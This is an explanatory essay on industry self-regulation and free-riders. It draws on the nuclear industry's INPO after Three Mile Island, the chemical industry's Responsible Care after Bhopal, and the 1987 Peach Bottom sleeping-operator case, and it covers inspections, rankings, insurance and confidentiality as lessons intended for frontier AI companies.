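# Industry self-regulation and free-riders: nuclear power, chemicals and the lessons for frontier AI

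## Why one company's accident harms its rivals, and why laggards persist anyway

In industry self-regulation, firms set rules for themselves and apply them through a body they fund, usually alongside government regulation. Two well-known American programmes grew out of disasters. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care some years after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. In both industries, companies that took safety seriously needed to change the conduct of those that did not, but had no authority over them. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would face the same difficulty if they tried to police one another.

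### Three Mile Island and Bhopal

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve then stuck open. Instruments in the control room showed it as closed, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. The operators did not realise that cooling water was pouring out, so they cut back the emergency supply, which uncovered the core. About half of the core melted, although engineers had no strong evidence of melting until 1985. People in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and investigators found no detectable health effects.

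The damage was therefore mostly financial, and the owner, General Public Utilities, suffered most. The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reported that the company had come close to a financial crisis and faced $500–600 million in decontamination and repairs. The clean-up eventually cost about $1 billion, according to Walker's history, also titled *Three Mile Island*. The owner's shareholders, customers and insurers paid about two-thirds of that, and other American electric companies helped pay the rest. The undamaged reactor next door stood idle until October 1985.

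Other utilities began paying much sooner. Between 7 and 17 May 1979 the NRC ordered every plant of a similar design to shut down, or to stay shut, until its owner had made urgent fixes. The owners included Duke Power, Florida Power and Toledo Edison (NRC, *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979*, 1979), which were linked to the accident because they had bought reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Rancho Seco in California could not resume operation until the NRC issued an order on 27 June, according to an NRC archive entry (2024). The NRC also stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences to any company while it worked out what had gone wrong. Taylor (1982), in *Three Mile Island-2*, put the cost of the modifications that followed at around $50 million for each nuclear plant in the country.

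The effect on other utilities' shareholders is harder to measure. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents*, reports an earlier study by Bowen, Castanias and Daley of 83 electric utilities, whose shares lost 4% on average in the five weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6%, and operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors lost 6.9%. Aktar also found that, over the first four trading days, firms already in trouble with the NRC lost about 2.6 percentage points more than otherwise similar firms. Investors could tell the bad operators apart to some extent, but they marked down the good ones too.

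Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) disagree in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. They tracked weekly returns for 60 weeks on either side of the accident and found that the other utilities, nuclear or not, had no persistent loss beyond what market movements would predict. When they allowed for changes in how risky the shares were, they found no significant abnormal loss even at General Public Utilities, which owned the plant. A test that cannot detect the owner's loss probably cannot rule out a loss of a few percent at other utilities. Still, the two sets of results together support at most a fall of several percent lasting some weeks, and a permanent loss of value remains unproven.

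The accident was only one of several reasons that reactor building ended in America. Utilities had cancelled 28 plants by early 1985, but Walker attributes this to weak demand for electricity, high interest rates and shoddy construction, among other causes. Orders for new reactors had already dropped from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Cancellations had also begun before the accident. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* reports a wave that ran from 1972 to 1990 and included 117 plants.

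Bhopal was a far worse disaster. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides, leaked from a plant in the Indian city. The American company Union Carbide held 50.9% of the subsidiary that owned the plant. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) gives figures of about 4,000 deaths and 200,000 injuries. Other estimates range from 2,500 to 10,000 deaths, according to EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India*. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blamed poor training and maintenance.

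After the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's shares fell about 32% relative to the market at their lowest. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) compared this with the losses at other American chemical companies. At their lowest, firms that worked with the same family of chemicals were down 2.7% and the remaining firms 1.7%, and both groups recovered fully within 20 trading days. Blacconiere and Patten also found a significant loss among the other firms, but it was smaller for those that had already disclosed more about their environmental record in their financial reports.

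The longer-lasting harm was to the industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Bhopal was the most prominent of several bad events in that decade, so it cannot explain the whole decline. The industry's own polling also showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

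Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why a good record does little to protect a company in these conditions. Outsiders can rarely observe how carefully a plant operates. A careful company can publish its figures, but they are hard to interpret without comparable figures from competitors, and publishing them may only give activists something to criticize. The industry's reputation then becomes a shared resource that benefits every firm, whether or not the firm helps maintain it.

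### Hostages, laggards and free-riders

Firms are mutual hostages when a serious accident at one of them damages them all. The phrase comes from Rees's 1994 book on nuclear safety, *Hostages of Each Other*. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities had formed a joint committee. According to Walker, they had seen that one badly run plant could undermine the finances of plants with excellent records.

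A laggard is a firm whose safety practice is well below that of its peers, whether or not it belongs to the industry body. A free-rider is a firm that enjoys the industry's good name, or the lighter regulation that comes with it, without bearing the cost of earning it. The same firm is often both, though a firm can also lag because it does not know any better. (Lenox uses the words more narrowly, for firms that stay out of a programme and firms that join it without improving.)

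Firms that are hostages to one another may still skimp on safety, even though they all stand to lose from an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 50 firms and each can save $20 million a year by skimping. Doing so adds 0.1 percentage points to the firm's yearly chance of a severe accident, which would cost the owner $5 billion and each of the other firms $1 billion. The added risk is therefore an expected loss of $5 million a year for the owner and $1 million for each of the others. Compared with an industry where nobody skimps, the yearly results are as follows.

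| Firm | Saving | Expected loss from its own accidents | Expected loss from other firms' accidents | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only firm that skimps | $20m | $5m | none | gains $15m |
| Each of the 49 careful firms beside it | none | none | $1m | loses $1m |
| Each firm, if all 50 skimp | $20m | $5m | $49m | loses $34m |

A firm that skimps alone comes out $15 million ahead, while the other 49 firms lose $49 million between them. If all 50 skimp, each ends up $34 million worse off than if none had. No firm can avoid this loss by behaving well on its own, because skimping leaves it $15 million better off whatever the others do.

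If the firms' fates were tied more closely, so that an accident cost every other firm $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the other 49 firms would lose $490 million a year because of the skimper and have ten times the reason to stop it. The skimper would still gain $15 million. Shared fate therefore motivates the other firms to police the skimper without motivating the skimper to behave. The skimper may gain even more than the table shows, because a company can't lose more than it has. A skimper worth $2 billion risks an expected loss of only $2 million a year, so it gains $18 million.

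A different problem arises when one firm's accident does little harm to the others. With these numbers, the other 49 firms together lose more than the skimping firm gains only if an accident costs each of them more than about $306 million. If it costs each of them $100 million, their combined expected loss from one firm's skimping is $4.9 million a year. Every firm would then be about $10 million better off if all of them skimped, and the people living near the plants would bear the danger. Such an industry has little financial reason to regulate itself. Chemical shares recovered quickly after Bhopal, which is some reason to doubt that an accident at one chemical firm does much harm to the others, although share prices over 20 trading days cannot capture a slow loss of public trust or the laws that might follow.

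### What it takes to deter a laggard

A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a laggard, such as expulsion, higher insurance premiums, a report to the regulator, or the removal of its managers. In the example, it has to cost the skimper more than $15 million a year if the others always catch it. If they catch it only half the time, the sanction must exceed $30 million, and if they catch it one time in ten, $150 million. Weaker inspection therefore requires harsher sanctions. Government fines in 1979 were far smaller than this. The NRC fined the operator of Three Mile Island a record $155,000, and the total would have been only $725,000 without a statutory cap.

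Someone also has to pay for inspectors. A firm that skimps on safety costs each careful firm $1 million a year, so together the careful firms would be willing to spend up to $49 million a year to stop it. But each would prefer that the others paid, so firms can free-ride on enforcement as well as on safety. An industry body with compulsory dues is one way around this.

An industry self-regulatory body has few ways to punish its members. Lenox gives the example of lobstermen in parts of New England, who cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfish. Companies cannot destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law restricts them from organising a boycott. A member can also resign rather than accept a punishment, so a penalty that depends on consent cannot exceed the value of membership. If membership is worth $10 million a year to a company that skimps on safety, the threat of expulsion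 will not outweigh a $15 million gain from skimping.

Membership can even make matters worse. Poor performers may join a programme because membership hides how poor they are, which is called adverse selection. Members may also cut their effort once membership shields them from outside pressure, which is called moral hazard. Suppose courts and regulators treat membership as a sign of diligence, and this halves what an accident costs the company responsible. The skimper's expected loss drops to $2.5 million and its gain rises to $17.5 million. King and Lenox compare the effect to a smoke screen that makes good and bad firms look alike. The effect lasts only while outsiders have no good way to check how firms perform.

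### Penalties or peer pressure

Scholars disagree about whether an industry can escape this trap without formal penalties. Those who follow the economist Mancur Olson, who wrote on collective action in 1965, hold that a large group generally cannot. Olson allowed exceptions for small groups, and for groups with a member big enough to gain from providing the common good at its own expense. The invented industry shows how size helps. If one company owned 17 of the 50 firms, an accident at one would cost it $5 billion there and $1 billion at each of its other 16. Skimping at any one of them would save $20 million but carry an expected loss of $21 million, so the company would be careful out of self-interest. King and Lenox suggest that DuPont was in roughly this position in chemicals. But a giant's good conduct does not restrain the small firms around it.

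Rees and others think informal pressure can do much to make laggards improve, partly because decisions are made by managers rather than companies. A chief executive whose plant comes last in a ranking read out to other chief executives is humiliated, and may go to some lengths to avoid a repeat, even though the humiliation doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Managers who spend years working to a common standard may also come to see skimping as disgraceful and stop calculating whether it pays.

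Some firms also lag out of ignorance, which penalties do little to cure. In 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had a series of failures much like those at Three Mile Island two years later, and an operator stopped the leak by closing another valve. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident concluded that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC had passed on a warning that could have prevented it. An industry body would have been worth having even if it only circulated such reports. The argument from good practice is strongest where the safer method also saves the firm money, because the $20 million saving from skimping then shrinks or disappears, and weakest where safety only adds cost.

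The two sides are closer than they first appear, since a follower of Olson could count public embarrassment as a sanction and ask whether it is large enough. They still disagree about whether embarrassment, habit and advice will change the behavior of a firm that has worked out it can ignore them. INPO had penalties to back up its persuasion, so its record alone cannot settle the question. Responsible Care had no penalties for more than a decade, which makes it a better test of informal pressure, though an imperfect one because it had to hold together about 180 companies making very different products.

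## How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects, ranks and presses its members

INPO has no legal power over any reactor. Unlike the NRC, it cannot fine a utility, suspend its licence or order it to shut a plant, so it relies on other people's opinions and on insurance. Much of what outsiders know about its methods comes from the institute itself, mainly from INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and a chapter its staff wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Both are better evidence of how the system is designed than of how well it works.

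### Why every utility joined

Leading figures in the industry formed INPO less than six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. (Wallace is a former chief operating officer of Constellation Energy, one of the utilities.) They had incorporated it before the presidential commission on the accident published its final report, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* points out. The commission concluded that merely meeting the government's requirements was not enough. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", a phrase quoted in GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). (GAO is the audit office of Congress.)

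No law requires a utility to join INPO. Yet when INPO wrote its chapter for the NRC in January 2025, every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously. There were 22 such organisations, down from 27 in 2007. INPO attributes this continuous membership to a shared recognition that what one utility does affects all the others.

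That explains why careful utilities wanted an institute, but not why careless ones joined it, since a firm is better off skimping on safety whatever its neighbours do. Careless utilities may have joined partly because INPO required little of its members at first. It began evaluating plants only in about 1981 and did not grade them until 1983 at the earliest. INPO now requires a great deal, but leaving would be expensive because a utility outside it would have trouble insuring its plants.

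The members govern the institute and pay for it. Its board consists of INPO's chief executive and the chief executives of member utilities. The budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from dues that depend on how many sites and reactors a utility has. That is a little under $1.2 million for each of the 95 reactors in the national liability scheme. Since every utility pays, none can free-ride on the inspections.

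The members of INPO's board run the plants it inspects, so they have a conflict of interest. INPO has an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry, but the council can only advise. INPO also avoids lobbying and publicity for nuclear power, which would damage its credibility as a judge. The better safeguard may be that each chief executive on the board has an interest in protecting only one company's plants and has reason to worry about all the others.

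Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, Wallace recalls, and senior executives responded with a review that gave the institute more authority and demanded more accountability. INPO's own history hints that the trouble was half-hearted participation. For the 1983 meeting of chief executives, its staff prepared indicators showing how far each station took part in INPO's programmes and how committed it was to them. There would have been little point in measuring this if everyone had been taking part in earnest.

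### One plant's evaluation

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a smaller visit. It calls the full review a WANO peer review, after the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which was founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. INPO runs that association's Atlanta centre.

By the time a plant is due for a full review, INPO already knows a good deal about it, because the plant sends in operating data every month and reports its mishaps and equipment failures. One INPO staff member, who watches about six plants, checks this material for early signs of decline. Where possible, INPO also sends people to observe a refuelling shutdown or some other large job, so that they see the plant at its busiest.

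A team of 18 to 25 people then arrives for a visit that lasts two weeks, according to Reliabilityweb. Some work for INPO, and others are on loan from other utilities. In 2007 a typical team included senior reactor operators from elsewhere, an experienced executive and somebody from the host utility. The industry expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments like these in 2025, in addition to about 70 who were working there for 18 months or two years.

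An inspector who does the same job at another plant is hard to fool and takes ideas home. But the inspector's own plant will be inspected too, which gives them a reason to be lenient. INPO's permanent staff have less reason to be, and in the system's early years their judgement determined a plant's overall assessment.

The team compares the plant with INPO's standards, called performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas, from maintenance and chemistry to leadership. INPO writes them with help from the industry but makes the final decisions. The standards describe the results a plant should achieve and, as GAO explains, let the utility decide how to achieve them. They are often stricter than the NRC's rules, and INPO concedes that plants find them difficult to meet consistently, so even a well-run plant can expect some criticism. The evaluators watch people at work and test control-room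 crews in simulated emergencies. They also assess the managers, which is harder to do from documents.

Inspectors also check whether the plant has learned from incidents at other plants. INPO analyses incidents from around the world and circulates reports on them at four levels of importance. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two. In 2007 or shortly before, a team checking on such recommendations found a transformer problem likely to lead to catastrophic failure, and the plant dealt with it in time.

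At the end of an inspection, INPO gives the plant an overall grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced. By 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for over a decade. Plants with a 3 or 4 tend to have managers who set low standards and are slow to criticise themselves, along with widespread equipment problems and gaps in staff knowledge. Because INPO keeps raising its standards, a plant that doesn't improve can get a lower grade.

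INPO tells the utility's chief executive the result in person at an exit meeting. The evaluators share their formal findings and also hunches they could not easily defend in writing, so the company can look into a problem before it shows up in the figures. INPO's board approved these private assessments after the 1983 meeting, and the numerical rating came later. Telling the chief executive matters because a plant manager may be part of the problem or may lack the money to fix it.

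The utility then replies in writing with what it will do about each weakness. INPO includes these promises in the final report, and the next team checks whether the utility kept them. INPO acts sooner on plants in poor shape. It sorts plants into three monitoring categories based on their performance and how likely they are to sustain it. Plants in the lowest category need a recovery plan with outside help, and INPO can single out the worst for "special focus". In 2007 this meant regular reviews by a special board, normally with executives from both INPO and the industry.

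INPO and its members often respond to a bad evaluation by helping the plant. In 2006 INPO made 289 assistance visits and took along 327 people from other utilities. Utilities also help each other less formally. According to Reliabilityweb, the River Bend plant in Louisiana had trouble controlling its reactor in 2006 and had to cut power several times. One of its operators called Ed McVey, a manager at the rival company Exelon whom he had met on an industry committee. McVey spent a week at the plant with the full support of his bosses, and River Bend adopted his suggestions over the following year. Such help is more useful than a penalty when a plant lags because its staff don't know how to improve it.

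In 2021 INPO began to spend less effort on the good plants. The smaller visit between full reviews now starts with a core team of four, and INPO adds more people if the plant's record raises concerns. This makes sense if the data identify the right plants, but a plant that looks better on paper than it is will get a smaller team to notice its problems.

### The closed ranking

Every year INPO holds a conference for its members' chief executives and top nuclear managers. According to Reliabilityweb, the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session. Wallace puts attendance at the conference at 100%, so the chief executive of a poorly performing plant can't easily skip it.

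A ranking applies pressure differently from a grade because somebody always comes last, however well the industry is doing. A utility that has improved can still fall in the ranking if others have improved faster. With grades, every plant could in principle earn a 1, and a chief executive with a 2 could call it a good result.

The ranking's effect also depends on who is in the room. A chief executive may be able to tell shareholders or journalists that INPO's standards are unreasonable, but this is harder to say to people who run the same kind of plant and meet the same standards. They would also share the consequences of an accident, so they have a motive to remember who came last. There are only about two dozen of them, and their companies lend each other staff. The ranking would probably put much less pressure on members if there were several hundred companies that had little to do with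 one another.

Shame does not work on everyone, however. A chief executive who thinks that INPO is wrong can sit through the session and change nothing.

### Sanctions, from mild to severe

INPO's board has approved a procedure for dealing with a member that ignores the institute, won't fix a serious safety problem or keeps performing badly. It starts with INPO's chief executive contacting the utility's chief executive. If that fails, INPO can go directly to the utility's board of directors. INPO has also had utilities appear before its own board, where the audience is mostly other chief executives.

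Approaching a company's directors has no direct cost to the company, but directors can dismiss a chief executive. INPO approached the directors of the Peach Bottom plant's owner after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. Wallace lists leadership changes and plant shutdowns among the possible results of INPO's pressure. INPO cannot order a shutdown, so it has to persuade the utility to shut the plant down.

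A second sanction concerns training. A utility needs accreditation for the programmes that train its operators, maintenance workers and technicians. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO supports but does not control, grants accreditation and can withdraw it or put a programme on probation. In 2007 each panel had five members, of whom no more than two could come from utilities. In 2006 the board considered 160 programmes from 27 stations and renewed 148. It put the other 12, at two stations, on probation for six months, and both stations had to spend heavily before they won renewal. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its training rules, so a utility that lost accreditation would presumably have to meet those rules another way.

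Bad evaluations can also make insurance more expensive. This is the only sanction that varies with performance and appears in the accounts every year. Wallace confirms that a plant's rating affects both the premium and how much is covered, but gives no figures. The size of the effect matters because, in the hypothetical industry described earlier, a firm that gained $15 million a year by skimping would ignore a $1 million surcharge.

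INPO can suspend a member that still does not respond, but by 2007 it had never done so. INPO wrote that suspension would significantly affect a utility's continued operation, partly because the utility would find it harder to get insurance. But suspension would also cut INPO off from the plant that most needed watching, and the other members would still suffer if that plant had an accident. A stubborn utility might therefore reasonably guess that INPO would delay suspension as long as it could.

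The last source of pressure is the NRC. When INPO's staff find something that federal rules require a utility to report, they first tell the utility's managers, who are supposed to report it themselves. If the managers don't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. Because this is a duty, INPO can't use it as a threat whenever it likes. The duty covers only breaches of the rules, and a plant can get a poor grade without breaking any. But a utility that defies INPO over a real violation knows the dispute will probably reach the NRC, which can close the plant.

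### Insurance for the plant and for the public

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacing its electricity while it is out of action. The accident at Three Mile Island caused both kinds of loss. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it insures, so a payout to one of them comes out of money that belongs to all.

Insurance can make people careless, because somebody else will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can counteract this, such as monitoring customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. (Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for frontier AI companies too.) An insurer can do these things only if it can tell good customers from bad. NEIL can, because the utilities have instructed INPO to share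 their evaluation reports with NEIL, which checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable.

The threat of suspension has force because insurance is tied to INPO membership. The NRC requires every reactor owner to carry insurance for damage on its own site, so a utility that lost its membership and could not replace its cover would also break the NRC's rules. A utility therefore cannot easily escape a penalty by resigning, because the ability to insure a reactor is worth far more than it could save by skimping on safety.

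The second insurance link comes from a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers harm to the public and does not depend on INPO membership. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. If an accident causes more damage than this, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must pay into a common fund. This payment is called a retrospective premium because it is due only after the accident.

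According to the NRC, the most that owners can owe is currently about $158 million per reactor for each accident. If a court finds that claims may exceed the money available, they can owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million.

| Source of money | Per reactor | All 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective premium | $158.0m | $15.01bn |
| Further 5% | $7.9m | $0.75bn |
| Total from reactor owners | $165.9m | $15.76bn |
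| Private insurance at the site of the accident | | $0.50bn |
| Total available | | $16.26bn |

A company with ten reactors could thus owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. INPO's 22 members would owe an average of more than $700 million, payable in yearly instalments. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

A reactor with a perfect record owes as much in retrospective premium as the one that had the accident, so the charge does not single out poor performers. NEIL's premiums do, at least in part, because they depend on each plant's performance.

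The fund pays only for harm to the public beyond the first $500 million, so an accident like Three Mile Island, which wrecked a reactor but hurt almost nobody outside the plant, would be unlikely to trigger it. Although the owners share liability for an accident, the law caps the total at $16.26 billion. If the damage were greater, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

### Why the reports are secret

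INPO does not publish its evaluations or grades. Utilities are not allowed to share the reports with outsiders, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. Chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, but INPO treats the detailed findings about each plant as private.

INPO officials told GAO in 1991 why they kept evaluations confidential. An evaluation depends on what people at the plant are willing to tell the visitors. An operator may admit to a colleague from another plant that a procedure doesn't work, or that the night shift is short of experienced people, but will be more careful if a newspaper could print it. The officials also thought that publicity would lead utilities to aim only for meeting the legal requirements, so that they could defend themselves against criticism, when INPO wanted them to exceed those requirements.

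This argument is plausible, though it comes from the organisation that benefits from the secrecy. It is strongest for individual workers' remarks and evaluators' hunches, and weaker for the overall grade, which INPO could publish without revealing who said what. But a utility that expected its grade to appear in the press would have more reason to hide problems from the evaluators and dispute their findings.

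The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, sued the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO's reports on incidents at reactors. In March 1990 a federal district court ruled for the NRC, finding that the agency would do its work less well if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO. In 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the result in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. It held that the government may withhold commercial information supplied voluntarily if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this test because INPO did not customarily release them.

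The case concerned reports on incidents. Evaluations of individual plants are even harder to obtain, because the NRC's inspectors may read them at the plant but may not take copies, and a freedom-of-information request covers only documents that an agency has. A few early evaluations did reach the NRC's files and are now in its public library, including a 52-page report on Browns Ferry from 1982 and a 39-page one on Hatch from 1983 (NRC, 2020).

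GAO found that the NRC's reliance on INPO had deprived the public of some safety warnings. When the NRC learns of a fault that might affect several plants, it normally sends the industry a notice that anyone can read. It issued about 90 notices a year in the period GAO examined, but in about 12 cases over two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the utilities. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. INPO sent the plants its own report first, so the NRC dropped the notice, and people living near the plants were not warned. Utilities still had to file public reports on individual events, so the public mainly lost the judgement that the same thing could happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whatever INPO had done.

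A bigger loss is that people who live near a reactor cannot find out whether it is rated 1 or 4. For them, membership works like the smoke screen that King and Lenox described. The people best placed to put pressure on a plant do have information about it, since NEIL and the NRC's inspectors can read the reports and the other chief executives see the ranking. But the public has to trust these people to do their job, with little means of checking.

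Even consultants studying worker safety for a federal commission on nuclear policy could not get a meeting with anyone at INPO in the eight weeks they had for the work, according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011). They still formed a high opinion of the industry's self-regulation. A National Research Council committee recommended in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) that the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission look for ways to tell the public more about how they assess safety culture, meaning the priority an organisation gives to safety in practice. The committee accepted that careless disclosure could discourage people from reporting problems.

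### What the NRC leaves to INPO

Officially, the NRC leaves none of its duties to INPO. It checks that plants obey the law, while INPO encourages them to do better than the law requires. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own inspections. In practice, the NRC has done less in several areas because INPO was already active there.

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent teams of experienced inspectors to examine how well utilities managed their plants. It increased these inspections from three in the 1979 fiscal year to ten in 1981. In 1982 it cut them back to between three and six a year, saying that INPO was making similar evaluations. The NRC staff in charge considered INPO's evaluations more thorough. The agency later replaced the inspections, for reasons unrelated to INPO, with a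 type that looked more closely at equipment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules for training and monitors the accreditation process, but the accrediting board decides whether a utility's training programmes are good enough. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, so utilities don't have to report the same numbers twice.

A regulator has difficulty penalising a company for its attitudes, but INPO can criticise a company's safety culture without proof of a violation. It examines safety culture in every evaluation and discusses it with the chief executive. The NRC also looks at safety culture in its inspections, and in 2011 it published a policy statement describing nine traits of a good one, such as leaders who show their commitment to safety and workers who can raise concerns without fear. The statement is not binding and contains no specific steps for putting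 it into practice.

The NRC and INPO have an agreement on how to work together, and the NRC can observe INPO's evaluations if the utility consents. In 1990 members of Congress complained that the NRC had granted a full-power licence to the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports on its safety. The NRC replied that it did not need to see every report, because utilities had to disclose serious problems anyway. Later that year it nevertheless told its inspectors to read all of INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem, but not to base regulatory action on the evaluations.

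This arrangement lets INPO keep its sources and the NRC keep its independence. It also means that an NRC inspector may read that a plant is badly run and take no official action unless there is a safety problem to pursue. NRC staff told GAO that this hardly mattered, because their inspectors usually knew about serious problems already. The staff could not name a case in which an INPO evaluation had led them to follow up a safety concern. Either the inspectors were that well informed, or the NRC was making little use of the most detailed assessments of American reactors that anyone produced.

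Leaving safety measures to the industry has sometimes gone wrong. The NRC once let utilities decide how to adopt guidelines for managing severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged. According to the National Research Council, an NRC task force checked on the guidelines after the 2011 Fukushima disaster and found that plants had implemented them inconsistently. The task force recommended replacing the voluntary programme with a binding rule.

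## Peach Bottom, 1987: a utility that ignored its peers

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania. For more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, INPO warned the company's top managers that it was in poor shape. These warnings would normally have stayed secret, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a letter to the company's directors in January 1988, and the company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC, which made them public (Austin 1988). Pate was a party to the dispute, but he attached the original reports and correspondence, and Austin accepted that the company's response had been inadequate.

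### The warnings

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that Peach Bottom's performance was declining. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and the managers suspected that headquarters would overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO told the chief executive, James Everett, and came back sooner than usual, in December 1985. This time it gave the plant a 5, the lowest possible grade. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit, and only three others had done as badly.

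The team listed 431 shortcomings, of which 141 concerned how people did their jobs. At the exit meeting in January 1986, the company's managers challenged the items that looked weak and won on four or five of them, and the discussion then focused on those. Six days later, Pate wrote to Everett that Everett's managers were using their experience to defend the plant when they should have been improving it. He added that nothing would change until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting and that his staff had raised their objections to help INPO improve its inspections. But he agreed that Peach Bottom needed significant improvement and promised not to rest until INPO rated it among the best.

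The plant was also slow to learn from other plants' mistakes. In December 1983 INPO wrote to utilities about operators mishandling control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, and followed up with a formal report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the report on the operators' reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986 Peach Bottom's own operators mishandled control rods. INPO's training specialist did not think training was a major cause, since the plant's courses covered the subject, but Pate went to Philadelphia to raise the matter with Everett and Austin.

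An INPO team that returned in April 1986 saw a technical adviser kick an operator behind the knee at the controls of a running reactor. On another occasion the adviser threw a pad of paper at an operator. Supervisors did not reprimand the adviser. Even so, when INPO evaluated the plant again that October, it saw some progress and raised the plant's grade to 4, though the number of repeated or carried-over findings had fallen only from 26 in 1984 to 23.

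### Asleep at the controls

INPO had missed the much worse problem of night-shift operators sleeping on duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that this had gone on for at least five months by the end of March 1987, so it had begun by about the time of INPO's October visit. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated.

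It came to light through six outside engineers from General Electric, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 and assigned to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw and, when that achieved nothing, told the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that its regional office received the information on 24 March. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running; the other was already down for refuelling.

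The NRC's inspectors had not exposed the practice either, although the agency kept three of them at the plant full time. In *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, Gutierrez (1987) reported to the agency's regional head a third-hand allegation that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector. The same file contains testimony that Thomas Murley, who ran the NRC's reactor office, gave to Maryland's members of Congress in 1988. Murley described an inspector who in June 1985 saw an operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been pretending to sleep, to fool the inspector.

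### Ten months of resistance

After the shutdown Everett asked INPO for help, and it put together a panel of four managers from utilities with strong records and one member of its own staff. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without first reviewing it properly with the panel. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and required the operators to undergo psychological assessment and commit to a new code of conduct.

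A committee of the company's directors asked Pate for a briefing. He told them on 28 August that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that headquarters had not changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. Austin went to see Pate on 10 September to rebut this, saying that consultants had found the problems were unique to Peach Bottom. The next day the president of the consulting firm told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had told Everett and Austin this weeks earlier.

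On 14 September, Everett and Austin nevertheless told the NRC's commissioners that the plant was mainly to blame. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, replied that their management problems at headquarters were just as serious, and that he was nowhere near authorising a restart. Austin later said he had expected roughly this reaction. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented further findings in late October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

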